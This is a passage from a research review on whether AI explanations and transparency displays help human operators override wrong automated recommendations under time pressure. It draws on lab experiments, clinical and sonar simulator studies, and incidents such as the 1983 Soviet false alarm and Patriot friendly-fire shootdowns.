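If RAIR falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and RSR from 0.80 to 0.75, people switch to a right answer in 35 of 100 chances instead of 40, and to a wrong answer in 25 of 100 chances instead of 20. They switch as often as before, but more of their switches are wrong. The falls in both measures therefore suggest that the deadline made people worse at telling good advice from bad, more than it made them defer.

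Participants had little ability to lose, because even before seeing the advice they told genuine reviews from fake ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They looked for typos, bad grammar and specific detail, while LIME sometimes highlighted words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review. Participants couldn't check such a highlight against anything they knew, however much time they had.

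The measurements are also noisy. Each participant judged eight reviews under the time limit, four with wrong advice and four with right. Their first answers were right about half the time, so a person's RAIR and RSR are each based on about two decisions. The accuracy figures can't make up for this, because Haduong and Smith write that the written reasons significantly raised accuracy but print identical accuracies for all three groups.

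Unlike the time limit, the penalty for wrong answers made people spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on the advice. With LIME highlights, RAIR rose under the penalty and RSR stayed the same. Highlights may work better for people who slow down, but Haduong and Smith report no significant change for LIME under either kind of pressure.

### Advice before or after one's own judgment

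In the hotel experiment, people judged each review before seeing the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the advice first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements using logic puzzles. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and had to work out the best medicine from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best but still effective one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

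Each recommendation came with one step of its reasoning, such as "low blood pressure", which participants could check against the rules. This kind of explanation is much easier to verify than a feature attribution.

In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but participants could keep working after it reached zero. They scored 1 for choosing the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best. Overreliance in this experiment is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people accepted.

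| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Own judgment first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). With the timer running, people who had to make their own judgment before seeing the advice accepted significantly fewer poor recommendations than people who saw the advice first. The people who judged first also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, which would be too long for a counter-drone operator who has ten seconds to decide.

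The timer made people who saw the AI's advice first much more likely to accept its mistakes, but this is barely visible in their average score, which fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The average for people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advice prevented most of the drop that the deadline would otherwise have caused.

Half of the poor recommendations were medicines that worked, so accepting one was a milder error than accepting that an armed drone was "harmless". The explanation may even have encouraged this error, because a reasoning step could confirm that a medicine suited the symptoms but couldn't show that a better one existed. Everyone who got advice also got the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

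Swaroop and colleagues first ran an experiment in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice was shown first, overreliance rose from 51% without a timer to 56% with one, which was not a significant difference. People who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which would have shrunk the difference. Operators who train against the clock might likewise keep hurrying when they have time to check.

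The effect of time pressure also depends on when people face it. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people always made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Giving people less time for that first judgment increased their reliance on the AI in some cases but not in others, while giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it.

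Anchoring could explain both this result and the one from the alien puzzles. People often start from the first answer they have and adjust it with effort. Under a deadline they stop adjusting sooner, so they end up closer to the AI's answer if they saw it first and closer to their own if they judged first. Anchoring also fits the face-matching result, where time pressure on the first judgment left people with a weak answer of their own and more to gain from the system's. It doesn't explain why RSR fell in the hotel experiment, since people who held to their first answers would have kept more of the right ones.

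If a display labels a track "hostile" as soon as it appears, anchoring should make operators override the label less often when the deadline is shorter, whether the label is right or wrong.

### Displays that show an aid's real reasons

In human factors research, automation transparency means displaying the reasons an aid actually used. It differs from a post-hoc explanation, which needs a separate procedure to reconstruct the reasons. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia and their collaborators have tested transparency in a series of experiments with one task. Participants choose one of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a robot boat, for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can spot it. Each score has a weight set for the mission, and conditions such as rain change some of the scores. An aid called the Recommender works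 out the better vehicle, and the participant accepts its choice or takes the other one.

The basic display shows how much weight the Recommender gave each score. The detailed display adds bar charts of the scores it calculated, with a symbol for each condition it included and the amount it added or subtracted for that condition. When the Recommender makes a mistake, it either leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect, so the chart has a missing symbol or a wrong number. Anyone who compares the chart with the map can find the mistake.

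Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. The detailed display made people's use of the advice more accurate and the shorter deadline made it less accurate, but the display did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. The abstract reports the display's benefit for both deadlines combined, so it doesn't establish that the display still helped at 12 seconds. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants detected fewer of the aid's errors at 12 seconds than at 25.

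The benefit also came mainly when the Recommender was right. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. With the detailed display, people accepted more correct recommendations but did not override more of the wrong ones. They also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. Their sensitivity (d′) rose, and so did their bias towards agreeing with the Recommender.

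People can become better at telling right from wrong recommendations without catching more wrong ones. For example, suppose the aid is right on 80 of 100 missions. The acceptance rates in the next table are close to those in one of the six experiments, but the override rates are invented.

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 14 | 14 |
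| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 88 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, c (higher means less ready to override) | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The detailed display prevents four needless overrides, which raises both accuracy and d′, but operators still miss the same six errors. That is a gain for a site where false alarms are the main concern, but the display doesn't reduce the main danger at a site guarding against explosives.

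*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports the same pattern in 131 students who had up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right 75% of the time. The detailed display clearly increased how often students accepted right recommendations but did not change how often they overrode wrong ones.

About half of those students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. If overriding a right recommendation is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the likelihood ratio needed to justify an override is 9 at 90% confidence but only 1.5 at 60%. When confidence was lower, students did override more wrong recommendations, but they also overrode more right ones, took longer and found the work harder. Overall, they made no better decisions than students without the confidence information, and the detailed display didn't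 help them use it.

Some experiments in the series found no benefit from transparency. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small amount to check the advice with a calculator. With the more transparent display, they used the calculator less and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. When a mistake would cost them more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

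The main exception is *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which people knew how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People may examine the charts only when they expect to find mistakes. Deployed systems are more likely to resemble the reliable aid.

Telling people to check carefully doesn't seem to be enough to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice (2025)*, participants whose trust was inappropriate got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't improve their decisions, but transparency again did.

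In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that extra information improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They also found signs that people studied the information more closely when they had no recommendation.

Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between the basic and detailed displays for each mission, on the theory that people pay more attention to information they ask for. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and time limits of 24 and 30 seconds. Participants chose the detailed display on 39% and 43% of missions, and in the first experiment they chose it more often for missions they rated as harder. In the second experiment, 24% never chose it and 14% always did. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display did.

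These two experiments also found no clear overall gain in sensitivity from the fixed detailed display. In the first, people accepted more correct recommendations (92% compared with 88%) and became more inclined to agree with the aid. A preview of each mission and frequent switching between displays may have weakened the benefit, so the researchers removed both for the second experiment. The gain was then closer to what they had found in earlier work.

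### Whether transparency sets a ceiling for post-hoc explanations

A heatmap of a neural network's output seems unlikely to do better than the Recommender's charts. The charts are perfectly faithful and contain the exact mistake, and the evidence needed to check them is on the same screen. A heatmap isn't guaranteed to have any of these advantages. If the charts don't help people catch more errors in 12 to 30 seconds, making heatmaps more faithful probably won't be enough.

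This argument is about how much an explanation reveals, but an operator in a hurry also needs to take it in quickly. A cruder explanation could be more useful than a perfect one that takes too long to read. Checking the charts means comparing up to three adjustments with the map and then weighing three scores for each of two vehicles, while seeing that a heatmap lies on a cloud may take only a second or two.

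Operators may also have information that the aid lacks, such as that a camera has iced over. None of these experiments tested that situation. In the vehicle task, everything relevant was on the screen, and participants could catch an error only by redoing part of the aid's work.

Practice might also help. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the detailed display made no difference to sensitivity in the first of three blocks, but in the last block, people using it had higher sensitivity than people using the basic display. The participants were students in a two-and-a-half-hour session, and they were still improving when it ended. The charts therefore plausibly set an upper limit on what a novice can get from an explanation that has to be checked step by step. The case for that limit is weaker for trained operators and simpler displays.

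### People who overrely and people who don't

Averages also conceal large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how many poor recommendations they accepted. Only the half that accepted fewer scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. Participants who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without a timer.

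Part of the difference in scores comes from how Swaroop and colleagues formed the groups, because accepting poor recommendations lowers a person's score. They therefore also formed the groups from the first half of the session and compared scores in the second half. The difference largely remained. They treat overreliance as a possible personal trait, but skill could also explain the result, because someone who is good at logic puzzles will notice more bad recommendations throughout the session. Standard questionnaires on personality and on enjoyment of thinking didn't significantly predict which group a person belonged to.

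Overreliers and the other participants seemed to need different displays under time pressure. On hard puzzles, overreliers scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to judge first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. A system could in principle observe operators for a while, then initially hide the advice from those who accept it too often. This was an exploratory analysis of the people who saw a random mix of arrangements, so the result needs a separate test.

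Without a timer, people who saw a random mix overrelied on advice shown first more than people who always got advice that way, as if its scarcity made it more valuable. With a timer, this difference disappeared, perhaps because overreliance was already high. A system that displays its advice only occasionally could therefore increase overreliance when operators aren't busy.

Operators' ability to concentrate may matter as much as their tendency to defer. *The benefits of automation transparency (2025)* reports that the detailed vehicle display improved decisions for people with good attention control (the ability to focus on what is relevant and ignore the rest), but not for people with poorer attention control. If fatigue or several simultaneous alarms weaken attention in the same way, a display might not help operators when they most need it. This is a guess based on differences between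 people, not on tests of tired operators.

In the hotel experiment, people who trusted the AI more switched to its correct advice less often and kept their own correct answers more often, the reverse of what one would expect. Haduong and Smith measured trust after the task, so participants' experience with the AI could have affected it.

### Separating the deadline from the explanation

Designers can seldom give operators more time, but they can choose what to show them. The useful comparison is therefore between people with and without an explanation under the same short deadline, but few of the experiments allow it.

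| Experiment | Time limits | Explanation | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 s | None | – |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 s | None | – |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 s | None | – |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Advisory 60 s, or no timer | One reasoning step | No AI at all |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 s for a bonus, or no limit | LIME or written reason | Advice alone |
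| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 s | The aid's real reasons | A less detailed display |

The fall in RAIR and RSR with LIME highlights measures the effect of the time limit, because it compares the same people using highlights with and without the limit. It isn't evidence against the highlights. Two invented cases show why this comparison isn't enough to judge the highlights, with figures giving the share of wrong recommendations that operators override.

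| | Ample time, label only | Ample time, heatmap | Short deadline, label only | Short deadline, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap still helps | 60% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Heatmap backfires | 60% | 70% | 50% | 45% |

In both cases, operators with heatmaps catch fewer errors when time is short. In one case they still catch 15 percentage points more than operators without heatmaps, and in the other they catch 5 points fewer. A significant fall in one group and a smaller, non-significant fall in another don't show which case applies, because the difference between the two falls may be due to chance. Haduong and Smith's statistical model includes terms for pressure and explanations but not for their interaction. They report no significant difference in RSR between LIME and advice alone.

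The vehicle experiments separate the two effects better. People used advice less accurately under the shorter deadline and more accurately with the detailed display, largely because the display prevented needless overrides. A designer could reasonably expect such a display to keep hurried operators from rejecting good recommendations, but has much less reason to expect it to help them reject bad ones.

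A direct test with two separate groups would need about 390 wrong recommendations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct overrides from 50% to 60%, even if every decision were independent. Haduong and Smith made the AI wrong half the time, so each of their groups faced about 400 wrong recommendations under the time limit. However, RSR counts only those where the person's first answer was right, or about 200. With an aid that errs once in 20 recommendations, each group would have to make about 7,800 decisions to face 390 wrong recommendations.

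## Simulator studies with trained operators

Most participants in the deadline experiments were students or online volunteers who learned the task during the session. Trained operators know what their sensors normally show and how those sensors fail, so they should have more to check an explanation against. Researchers have tested professionals with surgery replays and sonar images, and in a mock intensive-care ward and an air traffic control simulator. These tasks resemble real work more closely, but none of the studies shows how feature attributions affect how often operators override correctly or needlessly under a deadline.

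### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

The most favourable result comes from anaesthesia. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% saturation or lower in the next five minutes. A finger sensor shows such a fall only once it has begun. Prescience uses 3,905 features from the patient monitor, the anaesthesia machine and the patient's records. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 53,000 operations at two hospitals.

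The display gives the risk as odds compared with normal and uses Shapley values to divide it among the causes. The software calculates the values on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions multiply. In one example, a patient's odds are 2.4 times normal:

1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.2 (other factors) ≈ 2.4.

Tidal volume is the amount of gas the patient breathes out per breath. An anaesthetist can't change a patient's weight during an operation but can often increase the tidal volume, so they can use the explanation to decide what to do about the risk, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the estimate is right.

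The software computed the Shapley values on a server in less than five seconds. This delay hardly matters for a warning about the next five minutes, but it could take nearly half the time of a drone operator who has ten seconds to decide. To check the values, the researchers replaced one reading at a time with values from other patients and measured how much the model's output changed. The two sets of results agreed closely (R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for inhaled oxygen). Some agreement was likely because the Shapley calculation also replaces readings with typical values from other cases.

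Five practising anaesthetists then watched replays of recorded operations on a web page and estimated each patient's risk of low oxygen. For about half of the cases, they also saw Prescience's estimate and explanation. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a case followed by low oxygen got a higher risk estimate than one that wasn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

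| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly helped the anaesthetists (p < 0.0001 in both rows), but they always saw the estimate and the explanation together. Someone who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would have scored 0.81 during the operation, a gain of 0.15 over the unaided anaesthetists. The actual gain was 0.12, so the estimate alone is enough to account for all of it.

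Lundberg and colleagues also report that when anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, even with an explanation on the screen. The anaesthetists were adjusting a risk estimate rather than rejecting a recommended action, but these adjustments are the closest thing in the study to overrides.

The explanations may still have helped patients, but by preventing needless overrides, as the detailed displays did in the vehicle experiments. Without the explanations, the anaesthetists might have trusted Prescience less and departed from it more often.

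The replays also showed the anaesthetists only recorded data that Prescience had too, so they lacked the best reason to disagree with it, which is information it doesn't have. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist might notice that the finger sensor has slipped or that the surgeon is about to move the patient. The task was also simpler than real monitoring, because low oxygen followed in about a third of the moments tested during operations and the researchers left out borderline cases.

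The explanations could help anaesthetists correctly override a low risk estimate. Prescience learned from operations in which anaesthetists were already working to prevent low oxygen, so a low estimate may mean only that they usually fix the problem in time. Lundberg and colleagues expected the explanations to show when an estimate depended on the anaesthetist's own actions. For example, if the display attributed a low risk to extra oxygen, an anaesthetist who was about to reduce the oxygen would know not to rely on the estimate. The replay test measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether anaesthetists used the explanations in this way.

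### Later evidence from operating theatres

Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. According to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), they planned to refine Prescience and its interface before hospitals used it in operating rooms.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed research published up to March 2026. They report that no prospective trial has directly compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes during or after surgery, a comparison also missing from the replay study. They also point out that doctors already act on monitors whose workings they can't inspect, provided there is good evidence that the monitors help.

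A warning alone can bring a large benefit. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of software that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients in the warning group had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. The trial did not test the effect of explanations, but its result makes it more plausible that anaesthetists gained mainly from Prescience's predictions.

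Wang and colleagues also warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between closely related readings, such as systolic and mean arterial pressure. Both pressures usually come from the same cuff or arterial line. An anaesthetist who suspects a fault in that line might see two short bars instead of one long one, and underestimate how much the prediction depends on it.

### Heatmaps for sonar operators

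Research on naval mine hunting comes closer to separating the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Sonar operators search images of the seabed for possible mines with help from automatic target recognition software. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes tests on images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many positions along the sonar's path to produce a sharper picture. Operators received different levels of assistance, from none to a neural network's classification with a heatmap.

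The heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they lengthened response times, but half of the operators considered the heatmaps somewhat useful. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a related paper with the same findings, lists the measures as probability of classification, probability of false alarm and time taken.

These tests used the kinds of explanation, sensor and operator this report covers, so they are strong evidence against the idea that expertise is enough to make heatmaps useful. They don't show how heatmaps affected overrides. Heatmaps could have led operators to correct a few more of the network's errors but also reject a few more of its correct labels, leaving the quality of the final classifications unchanged. Counts of mines classified and false alarms don't show whether the network was right in each case.

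The longer response times matter more under a deadline, when reading the heatmap leaves less time to examine the sonar image itself.

The heatmaps may have added so little because of how objects appear in sonar images. An object on the seabed typically appears as a bright echo with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. Trained operators already look at both, and a rock can also produce both. A heatmap over the echo and the shadow would show only that the network had found an object, as would a heatmap centred on a drone.

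### Unsafe advice in a mock intensive-care ward

If heatmaps don't help trained operators much, the operators must catch bad advice in some other way. The most detailed evidence on how comes from a simulation centre at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The room had a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, and one of the researchers played a nurse.

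The doctors examined each patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with explanations, and the doctors could revise their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, which is close to an operator's choice to accept or override a recommendation.

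The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Four were safe, and two were dangerously high or low. One of the unsafe recommendations was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes doctors who would have let the recommendation through and asked for a senior opinion, so 83% is the better measure of overriding.

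In signal detection terms, the doctors' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5, the same as for the drone operator with the bare label. Their criterion was −0.2, compared with 0.51 for that operator, so they were much readier to override. If a more reliable system made only 5 unsafe recommendations in 100, and doctors overrode the same proportions of safe and unsafe ones, they would override about 4 unsafe recommendations and 28 safe ones, so only about one override in eight would be correct.

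Some of those 28 stops might still be reasonable. Doctors have no agreed best dose for sepsis, and the 38 doctors chose widely varying doses for the same patient before seeing any advice. A doctor who stops a safe recommendation may prefer another safe treatment, whereas an operator who overrides a correct drone label has made an error.

### How the doctors recognised unsafe advice

The screen showed four explanations at once:

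- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death if the dose changed
- the five most important inputs, which is a feature attribution
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings of where half of the 38 doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed these recordings in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, so the two papers describe the same experiment. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place.

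| Average fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 | +37% |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 | +25% |

Unsafe advice drew more attention to the screen (p = 0.002), and most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The doctors may well have looked at the explanations somewhat more too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect one reliably.

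The doctors also didn't look at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, and Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that they were trying to "debug" the recommendation. The doctors had probably compared the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen after examining the patient. Next to their own modest dose, an extreme one would have looked wrong without any explanation. The experiment can't confirm this, because every doctor chose a dose before seeing the advice.

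If this account is right, the doctors caught wrong recommendations mainly by comparing them with their own independent judgment, which takes time to form. The 19 doctors had no deadline and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. A hurried drone operator has no earlier judgment to compare with the label, so the doctors' high rate of correct overrides may not carry over to drone operators.

The results don't show that explanations are useless. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't have recognised unsafe advice from a change in the explanation. A faithful explanation of a real model might have looked different when the model recommended a dangerous dose. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many unsafe recommendations the doctors would have stopped without them.

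The errors were deliberately extreme, which probably made explanations less necessary. With a subtler error, a doctor might need to know why the AI had chosen the dose. But a subtle error is also harder to confirm, because the doctor's uncertainty about the right dose is larger than the difference between the AI's dose and their own.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest a better design with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Such a study would have to be much larger. If explanations halved the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors fail to reject, from 17% to 8.5%, researchers would need about 240 unsafe recommendations with explanations and 240 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two per doctor, that would require 120 doctors in each condition, even if every decision were independent.

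### What doctors looked at and what they found useful

Relative to its size on the screen, the feature attribution got the least attention of the four explanations. Doctors looked at it 3.3 times as much as they would have by chance, compared with 6.1 times for the past cases. This doesn't mean they used it less, because the attribution was a chart and the past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read.

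Yet the doctors rated the past cases as the least useful explanation, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while they rated explanations in general at 3.2 on average. A doctor's rating did not correlate with how much that doctor had looked at the explanation for any of the four types. Asking doctors what they found useful could easily mislead a designer choosing a display, as could relying on the sonar operators' divided opinions.

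A doctor can also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. In 46% of cases, doctors changed their own prescription after seeing the AI's. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give, so even a slight influence could produce a larger shift. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations does not measure this influence. A drone operator might similarly reject the label "hostile" but treat the track as more suspicious than the evidence warrants.

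Doctors could also ask a colleague, an option many operators lack. They wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Asking for help is sensible when advice seems odd but isn't clearly wrong, provided someone is available and the decision can wait.

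The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors out of a correct override. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind about stopping the advice. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the advice but then let it through. Most doctors resisted direct persuasion after they had formed their own view, but again, a short deadline may not leave time to form one.

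### Heatmaps for air traffic controllers

A display that shows the alternatives the software considered might give a hurried operator some of the benefit of an independent judgment. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested such a display in a simulator at France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training.

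The software used a genetic algorithm to find ways to keep aircraft apart. This kind of algorithm generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones, and repeatedly alters and recombines them. The software scored each set on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many times they changed direction. The plain display, BlackBox, showed the best solution and the instructions to give each pilot. The other display added a heatmap of paths the algorithm had explored, colored green if they kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red if they brought them closer.

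This heatmap shows the results of options the algorithm tried, which makes it closer to automation transparency. It is not a feature attribution, because it doesn't score the radar readings or flight data that led to the recommendation. A controller who wants to turn an aircraft left when the software recommends right can check whether the left turn is green. If an explanation only showed a flaw in the recommended turn, the controller would still have to find another solution.

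The display also takes some interpretation. Where green and red areas overlap, one aircraft can pass safely only if another changes course far enough. The software blurs each path before adding it to the map, so the edge of a green area isn't an exact boundary.

Cartocci and colleagues estimated mental workload from brain activity, using the ratio of theta waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back. Workload was lower with the heatmap than with the plain display (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). The two displays did not differ significantly in how much participants expected them to improve their work (p = 0.62) or in a brain-activity measure of acceptance (p = 0.07). A standard correction for testing four outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0125, so both favourable results are tentative.

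Neither result shows that controllers became better at overriding. Willingness to use a tool, like trust, is a poor guide to how well people override. Workload could have fallen because the heatmap saved controllers from working out alternative paths in their heads, which would probably help them reject a bad solution. It could also have fallen because the heatmap reassured them and they checked less, which would make them more likely to accept one. In the vehicle experiments, the detailed display also reduced reported workload without increasing correct overrides.

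Measuring performance could have distinguished these possibilities, but the researchers didn't record speed, accuracy or errors. They also don't describe any scenario in which the recommended solution was wrong. Without wrong recommendations, controllers can't make correct overrides, however good the explanation is.

The questionnaire results were favourable, but opinions in interviews after the sessions were more mixed. Students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts ultimately favoured the plain display. The experts worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide important information and draw too much of their attention. Participants thought it better suited to training and planning, where time matters less, than to live control.

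Cartocci and colleagues expect controllers' needs to differ by role. En-route controllers, who manage aircraft between airports, can plan further ahead and may have time to explore a heatmap. Tower controllers handle take-offs and landings and would need something much simpler, such as a coloured alert. Most of the experts had en-route experience, so even their doubts about clutter came from people used to having more time to decide.

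The interviews also suggest that controllers might not override the software when they should. When the software's solution differed from their own, some controllers, especially students, began to doubt themselves. Experts complained that the algorithm didn't fully capture their strategies, such as sharing delays among several flights. A controller may therefore disagree with the software for a good reason that the heatmap can't show.

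The heatmap could also make a wrong solution look safe. If the software had the wrong altitude for an aircraft, it would use that altitude both to choose a path and to colour the map, so the recommended path could be green even though it led to a conflict. A simulator test of overriding would need scenarios like this and scenarios in which the data were right but the algorithm chose badly, because the heatmap could expose only the second kind of error.

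## Deployed systems and the rules that govern them

Real incidents include recommendations that were wrong in ways nobody had planned, which most simulator studies lack. The records usually show whether an operator overrode the system, but they seldom describe the screen in detail and almost never show what the same operator would have done with a different display. The sample is also skewed, because investigators study disasters and famous escapes, while a needless override that did no harm rarely leads to a report. The records can show what operators relied on when they caught an error and what they lacked when they missed one, but not how much explanations help.

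### A missile warning in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Its satellites detected the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarms. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the warning, because a missile would arrive in about half an hour and the leadership needed time to respond. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a large red screen showed the word "launch" and that the system rated its warning at the highest level of reliability.

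Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who want a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the warning as a false alarm. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, ground radar had detected nothing, and the satellite system was new and not fully trusted. The radar evidence was weak at first, since ground radar can't see missiles still below the horizon. Petrov also admitted that he had been unsure. None of his reasons came from an explanation of how the software had reached its conclusion.

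A heatmap over the satellite image would probably have highlighted the bright spots, as it would have for a real launch. Petrov could have made better use of a warning that the sun was at an angle known to cause false alarms, but the designers would have had to know about that problem beforehand.

### Air defences that fired on friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system classifies radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. It also sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

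According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the system's classification of the Tornado as a hostile missile. The aircraft had not answered the IFF query. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't easily compare the track with the wider air picture. Their training had also emphasised recognising threats more than spotting false alarms.

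Sensor bars might have helped here. If a long bar had shown that the label depended on the missing IFF reply, a crew who knew that IFF was unreliable would have had reason to doubt the label. But they would still have needed another way to identify the aircraft, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile, and the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. An on-screen explanation could have helped only if someone had read it before the order to ready the launchers. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had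 trained operators to trust the software.

A more recent case shows that contradictory evidence can reach a screen without stopping an attack. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* puts both shots within about a minute. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed "blue tracks", the usual colour for friendly forces, on a contact the ship had treated as a cruise missile, and someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

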